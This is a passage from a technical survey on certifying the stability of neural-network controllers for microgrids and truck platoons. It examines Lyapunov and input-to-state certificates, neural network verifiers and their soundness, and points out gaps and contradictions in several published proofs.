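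The stability condition also does not cover a lasting load step, because it concerns the return to zero after a disturbance has ended, and a lasting step moves the equilibrium. For the sector $[0,1]$, the same inequality still applies to deviations from the new equilibrium, because the slopes of tanh and ReLU also lie between 0 and 1. This argument fails for the narrower sector because the slope of tanh falls to 0.07 at an input of 2. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) addresses this by centring the sectors on the new equilibrium.

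The proof also may not apply to the simulated network. It assumes a network without biases, the constants added inside each neuron. With tanh or ReLU, such a network outputs exactly zero when all its inputs are zero. Yet Kamal and colleagues report small non-zero commands at zero deviation and add a deadband to remove them, so the simulated network may have biases, or some rescaling of its data may have the same effect. The certificate also omits the deadband, which causes a visible jump in turbine power at 15.5 seconds.

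The reduced model may not match the detailed microgrid well. The published parameters include an inertia constant of 1 second and lags of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. With these values, and assuming the two diesel generators cover the whole 0.75 MW step, the reduced equations predict that frequency falls to about 58.9 Hz or lower at every droop setting for which they are stable. In the detailed simulation, it fell only to 59.35 Hz, so something outside the reduced model must limit the drop, perhaps loads that draw less power as voltage falls.

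The tests with two neural controllers are even further outside what the proof covers. Each controller uses measurements from its own generator and turbine, and the certificate covers only one such pair in isolation. Kamal and colleagues conclude that this design solves the long-standing problem of scale. The design does avoid communication between controllers, but two controllers in one simulated microgrid are weak evidence for this conclusion. A stability proof would also have to account for the power that flows between the pairs.

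### Jin and Lavaei's limits on the slope

In *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) also use frequency control on the New England grid as a test. They assume that a conventional controller already stabilises the grid, and they train neural networks to improve on it. Their stability certificate covers every controller whose slopes stay within certain limits.

| | Kamal and colleagues | Jin and Lavaei |
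|---|---|---|
| Certified model | linear, with one diesel generator and one turbine | New England grid with sine power flows and no line losses |
| Controllers covered | one trained network, if it matches the certified matrices | any controller within the slope limits, even while it is still learning |
| Property | return to rest without a disturbance | limited total deviation for a limited total disturbance |
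| Main condition on the state | neuron inputs stay within the assumed sector's range | angle differences stay within 60 degrees |
| Proven lowest frequency | none | none |

The property in the right-hand column is a finite $L_2$ gain. If the grid starts at rest, then at every time $T$

$$\int_0^T |y|^2\,dt \le \gamma^2\int_0^T |e|^2\,dt,$$

where $y$ contains the deviations in angle and frequency and $e$ is an extra signal added to the commands, such as the random exploration used in training. This rules out oscillations that keep growing after the disturbance ends, but it does not limit the peak. A deviation of 1 Hz for one second counts as much as 0.1 Hz for 100 seconds, although only the first would trigger load shedding.

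The slope limit is a Lipschitz constant $l$, which means that the output changes by at most $l$ times the change in the input. Jin and Lavaei could certify larger values of $l$ when they used more information about the controllers:

| Information about the controllers | Largest certified $l$ |
|---|---|
| overall slope limit only | 0.4 |
| which measurements each generator receives | 0.6 |
| also the usual direction of each response | 1.1 |

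The one-state system $x^+=0.9x+u(x)$ shows why direction matters so much. If the slope of $u$ may lie between $-l$ and $l$, the certificate requires $l<0.1$, because a slope of $+0.1$ cancels the system's natural decay. If the slope lies between $-l$ and $0.1l$, any $l$ below 1 is safe.

However, the value of 1.1 is less well supported than the other two. Jin and Lavaei enforced the overall limit by rescaling the network's weights whenever the network became too steep, but they inferred the directions from slopes observed during training. The theorem requires those directions to hold at every state in the region.

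In a typical test case, the learned controllers reduced the cost from 50.8 to 23.9. Controllers trained without slope limits did slightly better at first, but their performance began to decline after about 500 iterations, and they eventually destabilised the grid. The slope limits thus helped training as well as the proof.

For linear systems, Jin and Lavaei also prove that their test is exact for a somewhat larger family of controllers, in which each measurement contributes a separate function within a sector. If the test fails, some member of that family makes the system unstable, but the trained network may still be stable, as the ReLU with $c=-2$ shows.

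Kamal and colleagues' inequality contains the network's weights, so some steep networks that a general slope limit would exclude can satisfy it. But its size grows with the number of neurons, and Yin and colleagues warn that the solver's computation grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Their examples use 20 or 32 neurons. Jin and Lavaei's inequality does not depend on the size of the network.

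### Exact descriptions of the neurons

*Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) is conservative in the same way, so that its matrix inequalities can be solved. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, reduce this conservatism by describing each neuron exactly. For a ReLU, the three conditions that the reachable-set method uses allow only one output for each input. Their Lyapunov functions can also depend on the neurons' outputs.

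That is enough to prove the ReLU example with $c=-2$ stable. With $w$ again as the neuron's output, the function $V=x^2+w^2$ equals $2x^2$ for positive states and $x^2$ for negative ones. From $x=1$, $V$ falls from 2 to 1.21, and every later step reduces it by 19%. Tanh cannot be described exactly by polynomials, so Detailleur and colleagues propose a similar curve that can be.

Exact descriptions make the optimisation problems larger, though earlier related work handled networks of up to several hundred neurons. Deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron, so a fast test that accepts every stable controller is unlikely to exist.

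## Stability certificates learned on five trucks and applied to a hundred

Kamal and colleagues' certificate covers one generator with one turbine and ignores the power that flows to other generator-turbine pairs. A single Lyapunov function for the whole network would include those flows, but the amount of data needed to learn it quickly becomes unmanageable as the network grows. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents compositional techniques as the solution. These techniques analyse each agent separately and then combine the results.

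*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called NeurISS. ISS stands for input-to-state stability, where the "input" to each agent is the state of its neighbours. Each agent has its own controller and small Lyapunov function, both of which use only that agent's measurements.

### One small function per truck

The leading truck in the platoon drives freely, and the last truck keeps the total length roughly constant. The trucks in between should spread out evenly, so that the gap ahead of truck $i$, $f_i$, equals the gap behind it, $b_i$. Each of these trucks measures both gaps and its speed $v_i$. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons turns these three numbers into an acceleration, which the truck delivers without engine lag. The function $V_i$ depends on the same three numbers and should be zero when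 the two gaps are equal and positive otherwise.

The functions must satisfy a condition that links neighbours:

$$\text{if } V_i \ge \chi(V_j) \text{ for every neighbour } j, \text{ then } \dot V_i \le -\alpha V_i .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive rate and $\chi$ shrinks its input, so $\chi(a)<a$. In NeurISS, $\chi(a)$ is a learned fraction of $a$. An agent's value may therefore rise while a neighbour's is much higher, but it must be falling before it reaches the neighbour's value.

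Two agents with $\dot x_1=-x_1+0.4x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_2+0.4x_1$ and $V_i=x_i^2$ satisfy the condition with $\chi(a)=0.64a$ and $\alpha=1$. If $x_1^2$ is at least $0.64x_2^2$, then $x_2$ is at most 1.25 times the size of $x_1$, so the coupling term $0.4x_2$ is at most half the size of $x_1$, and $V_1$ falls at a rate of at least $x_1^2$. At $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=1$, $V_1$ rises, which the condition allows because 0.01 is less than 0.64. If the coupling were 1.2 instead of 0.4, each agent would still be stable alone, but both $V_1$ and $V_2$ would grow at $x_1=x_2=1$, and the condition would fail.

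### Why the largest value always falls

Let $V$ be the largest of the $V_i$ at a given moment. An agent with this value has neighbours whose values are no larger, so $V$ exceeds their shrunken values. The condition then forces the agent's value to fall at a rate of at least $\alpha V$. The same holds for every agent tied for the largest value, and by continuity all their values keep falling for a short time, whichever is largest next. Other agents' values may rise, but any that becomes the largest must then fall too. The largest value therefore shrinks exponentially, and every agent reaches its goal.

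This kind of argument is older than neural certificates. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) builds a Lyapunov function for a large network by scaling the Lyapunov functions of its parts. A 2011 theorem by Liu, Hill and Jiang compares each agent with the entire network. Zhang and colleagues reduce this to a comparison with the agent's neighbours, so each agent's condition can be checked locally.

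The older theory is less strict in that, for two agents, it allows one of the factors in $\chi$ to exceed 1 as long as their product stays below 1. For example, factors of 2 and 0.4 are acceptable because multiplying the first agent's function by 0.45 changes them to 0.9 and 0.89. NeurISS could learn this scaling, except where agents share one function, as most trucks in its platoon do.

### A contradiction in the platoon example

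The proof is sound, but no functions can satisfy its condition throughout this platoon. Suppose all gaps are 1 metre, one truck drives at 2 m/s and its neighbours drive at 1 m/s. Every truck has equal gaps, so every $V_i$ is zero. A tenth of a second later, the fast truck has about 0.9 metres ahead of it and 1.1 metres behind, so its value is above zero. But the proof shows that the largest value could never rise if the condition held. Such states are well inside the training range, which covers gaps from 0 to 2 metres and speeds from 0 to 4 m/s.

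The contradiction arises because the goal does not include speed. If the goal also required each truck to match a common speed, the trucks in this example would not be at the goal, and the contradiction would disappear.

### From five trucks to any number

An agent's condition depends only on its own dynamics and on the functions and controllers in its immediate neighbourhood. A short platoon's certificate therefore also applies to a long platoon if each truck in the long one has the same surroundings as some truck in the short one. Zhang and colleagues use this to extend a five-truck certificate to platoons of any greater length. The three middle trucks share one function and one controller, and each additional truck gets copies of both.

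Their version of the argument has a small gap. They match the second truck of the long platoon with truck 3 of the short one, but truck 3 has a middle truck on each side, while the second truck follows an end truck, which has a different function. The fix is to match the first two trucks with trucks 1 and 2, the last two with trucks 4 and 5, and all the others with truck 3. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* states the matching rule in a stricter form that rules out this error.

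The transfer also preserves the decay rate $\alpha$, so the largest value must fall as fast in a line of a hundred trucks as in a line of five. Many stable controllers can't do this. Suppose the leading and last trucks hold a constant speed, and each truck between them accelerates in m/s² by its gap ahead minus its gap behind, in metres, minus twice its excess speed in m/s. The platoon settles at any length, but a disturbance that stretches smoothly along the whole line halves in about 5 seconds with five trucks and in about 24 minutes with a hundred. This controller therefore can't have a transferable five-truck certificate, even if the goal includes speed, because the certificate would guarantee the same decay rate at every length.

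### One certificate for a range of parameters

The leader's speed affects the trucks behind it, but they cannot control it. Zhang and colleagues treat this speed as an unknown parameter between a minimum and a maximum. For a given state, $\dot V_i$ changes linearly with the leader's speed, so checking the two extremes is enough, as in Gates and colleagues' test with uncertain platoon models. Both checks must use the same $V_i$ and the same controller.

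The argument works for any parameter that enters the dynamics linearly. The usual engine model is linear in $1/\tau$, so two checks could cover a range of engine time constants if the truck model included the lag.

If the certificate is valid, the condition holds at every moment for every speed in the range, so the gaps would even out even while the leader accelerates and brakes. At the researchers' chosen rate for the platoon, $\alpha=1$, the largest value would fall below 1% of its starting level in five seconds. In their five-second tests, the tracking error does not converge to zero, which they attribute to the leader's fast changes of speed. More likely, the learned functions violate the condition in some of the states the trucks pass through.

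### What the training loss can and cannot ensure

The network's structure makes every $V_i$ non-negative and keeps the factor in $\chi$ below 1, whatever the weights. Only training can make the values fall. An "if A, then B" condition holds when A is false or B is true, but a yes-or-no value gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise both parts:

$$\mu_A\max\big(V_i-\max_j\chi(V_j)+1,\,0\big)+\mu_B\max\big(\dot V_i+\alpha V_i+1,\,0\big).$$

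The first term rewards an agent for having a lower value than its neighbours, and the second rewards a fast fall in that value. For the platoon, $\mu_A$ is 0.1 and $\mu_B$ is 50, so the second term dominates. Further terms push $V_i$ towards zero at sampled goal states and keep the controller close to a conventional controller. Training runs for 10,000 iterations, mostly with 2,048 random samples per iteration.

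This loss stays above zero even for a perfect certificate. The first term is always at least 1 for the agent with the largest value, and the second term equals 1 at the goal, where both $V_i$ and its slope are zero. The final loss therefore doesn't show whether the condition holds. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* uses a better loss for a condition of the same form. That loss is zero whenever either part of the condition holds by a chosen margin.

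### Tests on small networks

Zhang and colleagues trained each method four times on each system. The table shows the average reward and its standard deviation. A higher reward means a smaller accumulated error.

| Controller | Five trucks | Five microgrids | Distribution grid with eight nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurISS | 2,055 ± 96 | 2,027 ± 18 | 2,484 ± 2 |
| Conventional (LQR for trucks, droop for grids) | 1,895 ± 5 | 1,431 ± 55 | 2,252 ± 0 |
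| One neural Lyapunov function for the whole network | 1,979 ± 8 | 1,887 ± 27 | 1,078 ± 661 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 1,489 ± 125 | 1,971 ± 44 | 1,087 ± 1 |
| PPO with a learned Lyapunov function | 707 ± 301 | 2,235 ± 35 | 1,086 ± 2 |
| MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO | 1,881 ± 155 | 1,935 ± 150 | 1,086 ± 0 |

LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is a standard way to compute the best linear controller for a linear model. For the trucks, NeurISS has the highest average, but its lead over the single Lyapunov function is smaller than the variation between its own runs. For the microgrids, PPO with a learned Lyapunov function does better than NeurISS. The researchers explain that NeurISS is designed only to reach the goal, while reinforcement learning also rewards speed.

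The distribution-grid result is less dramatic than it looks. The three reinforcement-learning controllers have almost identical scores because they all quickly drove the grid into states for which the simulator found no solution, and the researchers then assigned a score based on a 10% voltage error. The comparison with droop is more informative. NeurISS earns about 10% more reward than droop, but every test on this grid started from the same state.

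### A hundred trucks

Zhang and colleagues tested the controllers from the five-truck platoon on a line of 100 trucks without retraining them. NeurISS earned a reward of 1,920, compared with 1,813 for LQR and 1,817 for MAPPO. Its lead over LQR is several times the variation between runs, but MAPPO's reward varied by 177, so the evidence of an advantage over MAPPO is weaker. Across the large tests, which also include 100 drones, Zhang and colleagues report tracking errors up to 75% lower than those of reinforcement learning.

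The result shows that the controllers keep working in a much longer line, at least for five seconds. But the starting gaps were random numbers between 0.6 and 1.4, so most of the error consisted of differences between adjacent gaps, which a truck can correct by itself. A line whose gaps widen steadily from 0.6 at the front to 1.4 at the back would be a harder test. With 100 trucks, each would have only 0.008 more space behind it than ahead, compared with 0.16 in a line of five. Each of the 100 would be almost at its goal, although the last gap is more than twice the first. Measuring error truck by truck therefore understates uneven spacing in a long platoon.

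### Voltage, phase angle and collisions

Neither power test concerns frequency limits. On the distribution grid, the controllers adjust reactive power to bring the voltage to its nominal value. In the microgrid test, each agent's state is a phase angle and a voltage. Frequency deviation appears only as the rate at which the angle changes, and nothing in the goal limits it. An angle that returns from 2 radians to zero in one second implies an average deviation of 0.32 Hz, which is outside Britain's standard range of 0.2 Hz either side of nominal. The model also lacks the rotating inertia found in the swing equation, so the frequency can jump the moment a command changes.

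Even a valid stability certificate would not rule out a collision in the platoon. Each truck's goal is to have equal gaps ahead and behind, so a truck with no space on either side meets it. The platoon's total length determines its final spacing, but two trucks could collide before the platoon settles. Ruling out collisions requires a different certificate, such as a barrier function for the gaps.

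### Candidates until someone verifies them

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe the controllers as certifiably stable for up to 100 agents. Their list of limitations is more accurate. There they write that the method learns from finite samples without verifying the result, so the functions are in some sense "only candidate ISS Lyapunov functions". They add that the method requires known agent dynamics and that the transfer requires strong symmetry.

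*Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of such methods, explains that even zero loss on the training samples is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. Random sampling with a margin gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. For a guarantee that holds with certainty, the survey describes checking grids of points with a margin, like the one Zhou and colleagues use for model error, and using solvers that return any violations as new training data.

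NeurISS is well suited to such a check. With the corrected matching, five local conditions would cover a platoon of any length, and each involves at most four gaps and three speeds. Seven variables are manageable for a solver, but a grid with 100 values for each would have 100 trillion points. For the platoon as defined, any complete check would find violations because of the contradiction described above.

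Later work verifies the certificates formally. Zhou and colleagues verify theirs and use NeurISS as a baseline. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) obtains a formal guarantee from samples alone. It requires the agents to be monotone, meaning that raising a state or an input never lowers any later state. Samples on the boundary of a region then limit what can happen inside it, so the method doesn't need a dense grid of samples.

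## Verified limits on how disturbances spread through platoons and microgrids

Zhou and colleagues (2025) learn small functions much like those of NeurISS, but they check them with a neural-network verifier and retrain until it finds no violation. Their condition also includes a term for outside disturbances, so a valid certificate limits how far a disturbance can push any agent, however many agents there are.

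### A bound that does not depend on length

Each agent has a function $V_i$ that is zero at its resting state and grows with the size of its deviation. At every step it must satisfy

$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \gamma_{ii}V_i(x_{i,k}) + \sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\gamma_{ij}V_j(x_{j,k}) + \psi\,|d_{i,k}|.$$

The coupling gains $\gamma_{ij}$ limit how much each neighbour can contribute to an agent's next value, and the disturbance gain $\psi$ limits how much the disturbance can contribute. Each agent's coupling gains, including its own $\gamma_{ii}$, must sum to at most $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon > 0$ is the same for all agents.

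Suppose each vehicle's own gain is 0.6, the gain for the vehicle ahead is 0.3, and $\psi$ is 1. Let $V$ be the largest value anywhere in the platoon and $D$ the largest disturbance. No vehicle's next value can exceed $0.6V+0.3V+D$, which is $0.9V+D$. If $V$ starts at 20 and $D$ is 1, the largest value is at most 19 after one step and 18.1 after two, and the bound approaches 10. In general,

$$V_k \le (1-\varepsilon)^k V_0 + \frac{\psi D}{\varepsilon}.$$

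With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound settles at ten times the disturbance. The calculation does not use the number of vehicles, so the bound is the same for five vehicles and five hundred. If the gain for the vehicle ahead were 0.5 instead, the sum would be 1.1, and if all vehicles had the same value, the condition would allow that value to grow by 10% at every step.

Converting a limit on $V_i$ into a limit in metres or hertz requires a lower bound on $V_i$. For example, if $V_i$ is always at least twice the size of the state, the state settles within five times the size of the disturbance. In a microgrid, the state includes the frequency deviation, so this would limit the frequency for all time. None of the proofs for learned frequency controllers described so far does this. But Zhou and colleagues do not report their values of $\varepsilon$ and $\psi$ or the lower bound on $V_i$, so their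 result gives no limit in hertz.

### How a verifier checks the condition

Moving all terms of the condition to one side gives a single function that must never be negative. It chains together the controller, the model of the dynamics and the functions $V_i$, so the verifier has to analyse all of them at once.

Take a state $x$ that moves to $0.5x$ at each step, with $V=|x|$, and suppose that $V$ must fall by at least 10% per step. The verifier must then show that

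$$0.9|x|-|0.5x| \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

Since $|x|=\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$, this is a small ReLU network. Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN handles such a problem. If a neuron's input $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $u$, the tool encloses the neuron's output between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \le \max(z,0) \le \frac{u(z-\ell)}{u-\ell},$$

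where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. It carries these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear lower bound in terms of the original input. The lowest value of a linear function over a box is always at a corner, so it is easy to compute.

In the example, the true minimum is 0, but the best lower bound from the first pass is −0.5, which is too loose to prove that the function is never negative. The tool then splits the range at zero. For $x$ between 0 and 1, every ReLU input has a known sign, so the enclosing lines become exact and the function is $0.4x$, which is never negative. The same reasoning covers the other half and completes the proof.

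Real problems need many more splits. α,β-CROWN usually splits the input variable with the largest product of width and slope, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. Sometimes one pass is enough, as with the one-neuron system that illustrated the reachable-set method. There, the straight lines give the exact minimum of −0.75, whereas the semidefinite program gave −0.875.

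Before computing any bounds, the tool searches for a counterexample by adjusting many trial inputs to lower the function's value towards a violation. If the state moved to $-1.1x$ instead of $0.5x$, the function would be $-0.2|x|$, and the search would find a violation at once. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within the time limit, it returns "unknown".

Marabou, the other tool that Zhou and colleagues suggest, treats each ReLU as a choice between two linear pieces. It works through the combinations of these choices and discards whole groups that no input can produce. Zhou and colleagues do not say which tool produced each result.

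### The counterexample loop

The first round of training rarely satisfies the condition everywhere, so Zhou and colleagues repeat three steps. They train the controllers, the functions $V_i$ and the coupling gains together, run the verifier on the result, and add any counterexample to the training data. They also add 20 slightly altered copies of each counterexample, so that the networks learn the right behaviour around the point instead of memorising it.

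The training loss penalises violations of the condition and departures from the original controller. The rule on the gains needs no penalty, because the software rescales each agent's gains to sum to exactly $1-\varepsilon$. Starting from 30,000 samples, the loop needed two rounds for the platoon and six for the microgrid. The controllers and the functions $V_i$ are three-layer ReLU networks with 64 neurons per hidden layer.

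Such a loop is not guaranteed to end. Li and colleagues add that it typically needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's own bounds in the training objective. Those bounds consist of ordinary matrix operations, so gradient descent can improve them directly. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, certified training produced a model that took a fifth of the time to verify.

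### The margin for errors in the learned model

Because the verifier checks a learned model of the dynamics, the condition includes the margin described in the opening section. This margin is at least $L_V\eta$, where $\eta$ is now the bound on the model's one-step error and $L_V$ is again the steepness of $V_i$.

The published condition subtracts this margin from the right-hand side, which makes the condition impossible to satisfy at rest. With no disturbance and every agent at its resting state, the right-hand side is $-L_V\eta$ or lower, but $V_i$ can't be negative. A simple repair is to leave out the margin and treat the model's error as another disturbance. The bound then settles at

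$$\frac{\psi D + L_V\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

instead of $\psi D/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $L_V=1$ and $\eta=0.02$, the proof would guarantee only that $V$ ends up within 0.2 of zero even when nothing disturbs the system.

The error bound $\eta$ may be much larger than that, because it includes the allowance for the space between the points of the sampling grid:

$$\eta = \hat\eta + \tfrac12\,(L_f+L_{\tilde f})\,|\Delta|.$$

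Here $\hat\eta$ is the largest error measured, $|\Delta|$ is the length of the diagonal of one grid cell, and the two constants limit how sharply the true and the learned dynamics can vary. In the platoon, a vehicle's next state depends at least on its own gap and speed and those of the vehicle ahead. If the grid points are 0.1 apart in each of these four variables, the diagonal is 0.2. Both constants are about 1 or more, because an extra metre of gap now is still an extra metre one step later. The allowance is therefore at least about 0.2, even if the model is perfect at every grid point. Reducing it to 0.02 would take 10,000 times as many points, which is a trillion if each variable covers ten units. The theorem for systems with a learned controller multiplies the allowance again, by one plus the controller's steepness.

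Much of this pessimism is avoidable in a platoon, because the next gap follows from the current gap and speeds by simple arithmetic. Only the human drivers' response has to be learned, but the method's assumptions are weakest for that part. The method treats the constant $L_f$ as known from physics, yet no law of physics limits how sharply a driver reacts to a small change in the gap. Measuring the error on a grid would also require putting a driver in every combination of gap and speed, including near-collisions. The simulations avoid both problems by using a known formula in place of the driver.

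### Fifty vehicles and fifty inverters

Zhou and colleagues compared training and verifying every agent in a large system with training and verifying only one agent of each kind and copying the result to the others.

| System | Agents | Every agent | One agent of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
| Platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,108 s |
| Microgrid | 10 | over 4 hours | 920 s |
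| Microgrid | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,051 s |

The times in the last column hardly depend on the number of agents because the work is nearly the same. In the platoon, training takes almost all of the time, and verification takes less than a minute. In the microgrid, verification takes longer than training. When five vehicles joined a verified platoon of five, reusing the old certificates cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds, but total time only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds.

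The theorem used to justify the copying has an error. It requires a one-to-one match between the agents of the new system and those of the verified one, which cannot exist when the new system is larger. The local argument from the previous section avoids this problem because it matches each agent's surroundings separately.

Another theorem allows vehicles to differ from one another. Like NeurISS, it requires checks only at the extreme parameter values, but it also requires every $V_i$ to be convex. Convexity matters because the condition involves $V_i$ at the next state, and mixing two models mixes their next states. A convex $V_i$ is no higher at the mixed state than the same mixture of its values at the two next states. The ReLU networks in the tests are not built to be convex, so those certificates can't rely on this theorem.

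### Speed waves in the platoon

To test string stability directly, the researchers made the platoon's speed vary as a sine wave and recorded the largest gain from any vehicle to the next. They compared the verified controllers with the original controller, which they had trained by reinforcement learning, and with NeurISS, whose certificates were unverified.

| Controller | Wave of 4 m/s | Wave of 7 m/s |
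|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.001 | 4.606 |
| NeurISS | 0.995 | 1.116 |
| Verified | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The original controller is almost string stable for the smaller wave but fails badly for the larger one. At this period, the larger wave (7 m/s) requires accelerations of up to 2.9 m/s², compared with 1.7 m/s² for the smaller one. An analysis of small disturbances alone would have missed this failure. Only the verified controller passes both tests.

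However, both results are for waves with a period of 15 seconds, and a platoon can damp those while amplifying slower ones. The commercial car described in the section on platoon requirements amplified 40-second waves, but its fitted model, without the sensing delay, has a gain of 0.75 at 15 seconds, so the car would have passed this test. Zhou and colleagues say they tried various frequencies and amplitudes, but they report gains for only these two waves. For the microgrid, they report no gains, only a simulation in which the frequencies recover after a disturbance at one inverter.

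### A bound on size and a gain below 1

The simulations measure the gain, whereas the theorem bounds every agent's deviation by a number that does not depend on the length of the platoon. Suppose the lead vehicle slows by 5 m/s and every follower, whether there are ten or a thousand, slows by 12 m/s. This satisfies such a bound, but the gain from the leader to the first follower is 2.4. Conversely, suppose every vehicle passes on a slowdown at its original size and adds 0.1 m/s of its own. The gain never exceeds 1, but these additions alone would slow the fiftieth vehicle by 5 m/s and the five-hundredth by 50 m/s.

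The condition implies somewhat more than the theorem states. If only the front of the platoon is disturbed and each vehicle depends only on the one ahead, gains of 0.6 and 0.3 imply that each vehicle's peak value of $V$ is at most $0.3/(1-0.6)=0.75$ of the peak ahead of it. Speed deviations can still grow from one vehicle to the next, because $V$ also includes the gap error. A vehicle with a large gap error and a small speed error may be followed by one with the reverse.

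But a platoon cannot meet this shrinking requirement. Suppose the resting speed is 20 m/s, and two neighbouring automated vehicles share one function $V$ and both drive at 21 m/s, each at its controller's target gap for that speed. Nothing changes in the next step, so the follower's $V$ stays the same. The condition requires the new value to be at most 0.9 times the old one, which is impossible because $V$ is positive when the vehicles are not at their resting state.

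Every continuous controller that keeps a stable gap has such states. The gain for very slow changes is always 1, but the condition requires every change to shrink by a fixed fraction. Using a separate function for each vehicle would avoid the contradiction only up to a limited platoon length, because each vehicle's function would have to give the same state a lower value than the function of the vehicle ahead does.

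A complete check of the published condition, with copied functions, should therefore have found violations in the platoon. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the verifier reported none. Perhaps the check covered a smaller set of states, or allowed a tolerance that the paper doesn't mention. The gains in the table are still evidence that the retrained controller is better than the original, but they come from simulation. The microgrid avoids this contradiction if its controllers return every phase angle to a fixed reference, because a shared deviation then can't persist.

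### Staying inside the verified region

The verifier checks the condition only for states in a chosen region, so the bound applies only as long as every agent stays there. Zhou and colleagues do not prove that it does. A vehicle can leave the region even while its $V$ is falling, for example if it is at the edge of the permitted range of gaps and its speed takes it further out. The condition has not been verified outside the region, so $V$ could rise again there.

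Li and colleagues describe the missing check. The engineer chooses a level $\rho$ and uses the verifier to show that, from every state in the region that has $V$ below $\rho$, the next state is also in the region. The disturbance must also be small enough that $V$ can't rise above $\rho$. With gains that sum to 0.9 and a disturbance of up to 0.1, a level of 1 is just high enough, because $0.9\times1+0.1=1$. If the disturbance can reach 0.2, the level must be at least 2, and the check must then cover more states, possibly including some from which an agent can leave the region. The check therefore limits how large a disturbance the certificate can cover, while the theorem of Zhou and colleagues has no such limit.

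### When the verifier is wrong

All of this assumes that the verifier's answer is correct. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. The main tools use algorithms that are sound in theory, but a programming error or rounding can still produce a false proof.

To find such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to contain hidden violations. They kept only the 206 violations that strong search methods failed to find, then tested whether verifiers would wrongly report that none existed. For one image network, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported proofs for all nine such cases when it split on neurons, and for six when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT made the same kind of error. Both tools used a software library that gave wrong bounds when averaging layers did not have the setting it assumed. The library's developers have since corrected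 it. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified all ten cases for a network with tanh activations and 19 of 20 for a transformer. The cause remains unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect its link to an outside optimisation program.

No tool gave a false proof for plain fully connected ReLU networks, the type that the platoon and microgrid controllers use. That is reassuring, but the benchmark has only 31 hidden violations in such networks, and the functions that a controller verifier checks include more than the network, such as the model of the dynamics. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the yearly competition for these tools now includes a version of the benchmark. Every case in this version contains a violation, so entrants know in advance that "verified" is always wrong. The original benchmark included ordinary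 cases to prevent this.

Rounding is harder to eliminate. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$, which equals 1 but comes out as 0 in standard double precision when the computer rounds down. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic or a particular order of operations may therefore not hold for the network that runs in the vehicle. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such failures and found inputs that violated properties a verifier had reported as proved.

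A verifier can account for rounding errors by rounding every operation in the pessimistic direction, so that the computed range always contains the exact result. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that does this on CPUs but not on the GPUs that make large checks fast. Users can also switch the feature off to save time. Some tools can instead output a proof that a separate program can check. For a small controller with moderate weights, rounding errors should be far smaller than the margin that a learned model needs anyway. They matter most near the resting state, where both sides of the condition approach zero, leaving no margin.

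### Messages that arrive late

The 2025 condition assumes that each agent knows its neighbours' current states. A 2026 follow-up, *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems*, allows messages to arrive up to $\tau$ steps late. Each agent still measures its own state and carries out its own commands without delay. With 0.1-second steps, a five-step delay means that a follower reacts to what the vehicle ahead was doing half a second earlier.

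With delays, an agent's $V$ may rise because of an old message even though its neighbours have since calmed down. A classical idea named after Boris Razumikhin deals with this by requiring $V$ to fall only when it is already close to its highest recent level. In the follow-up, the requirement applies to agent $i$ when

$$\max_{j,\;1\le s\le\tau} V_j(x_{j,k-s}) \le p\,V_i(x_{i,k}),$$

where $j$ covers the agent and its neighbours and $p$ is slightly above 1. The agent must then satisfy the 2025 condition at that step. With $p=1.01$, suppose the highest recent value nearby is 1. An agent whose value is 0.995 must satisfy the condition, whereas one whose value is 0.5 need not.

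The theorem has a gap, because nothing limits how far the second agent's value can jump in the next step. The proof bounds that agent's present value and then treats this as if it were a bound on the future. Two agents with non-negative states $x$ and $y$ and messages one step late show what can go wrong:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 3\max(y_{k-1}-1.01x_k,\,0),$$

$$y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k + 3\max(x_{k-1}-1.01y_k,\,0).$$

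With each agent's state as its own $V$, the system meets every condition of the theorem, because whenever the requirement applies to an agent, the second term in its equation is zero and its value halves. But if $x$ has been at 0 and $y$ at 1, the values grow without limit, with $x$ jumping to 3 after one step, $y$ to 8.4 after three and $x$ to 24 after five.

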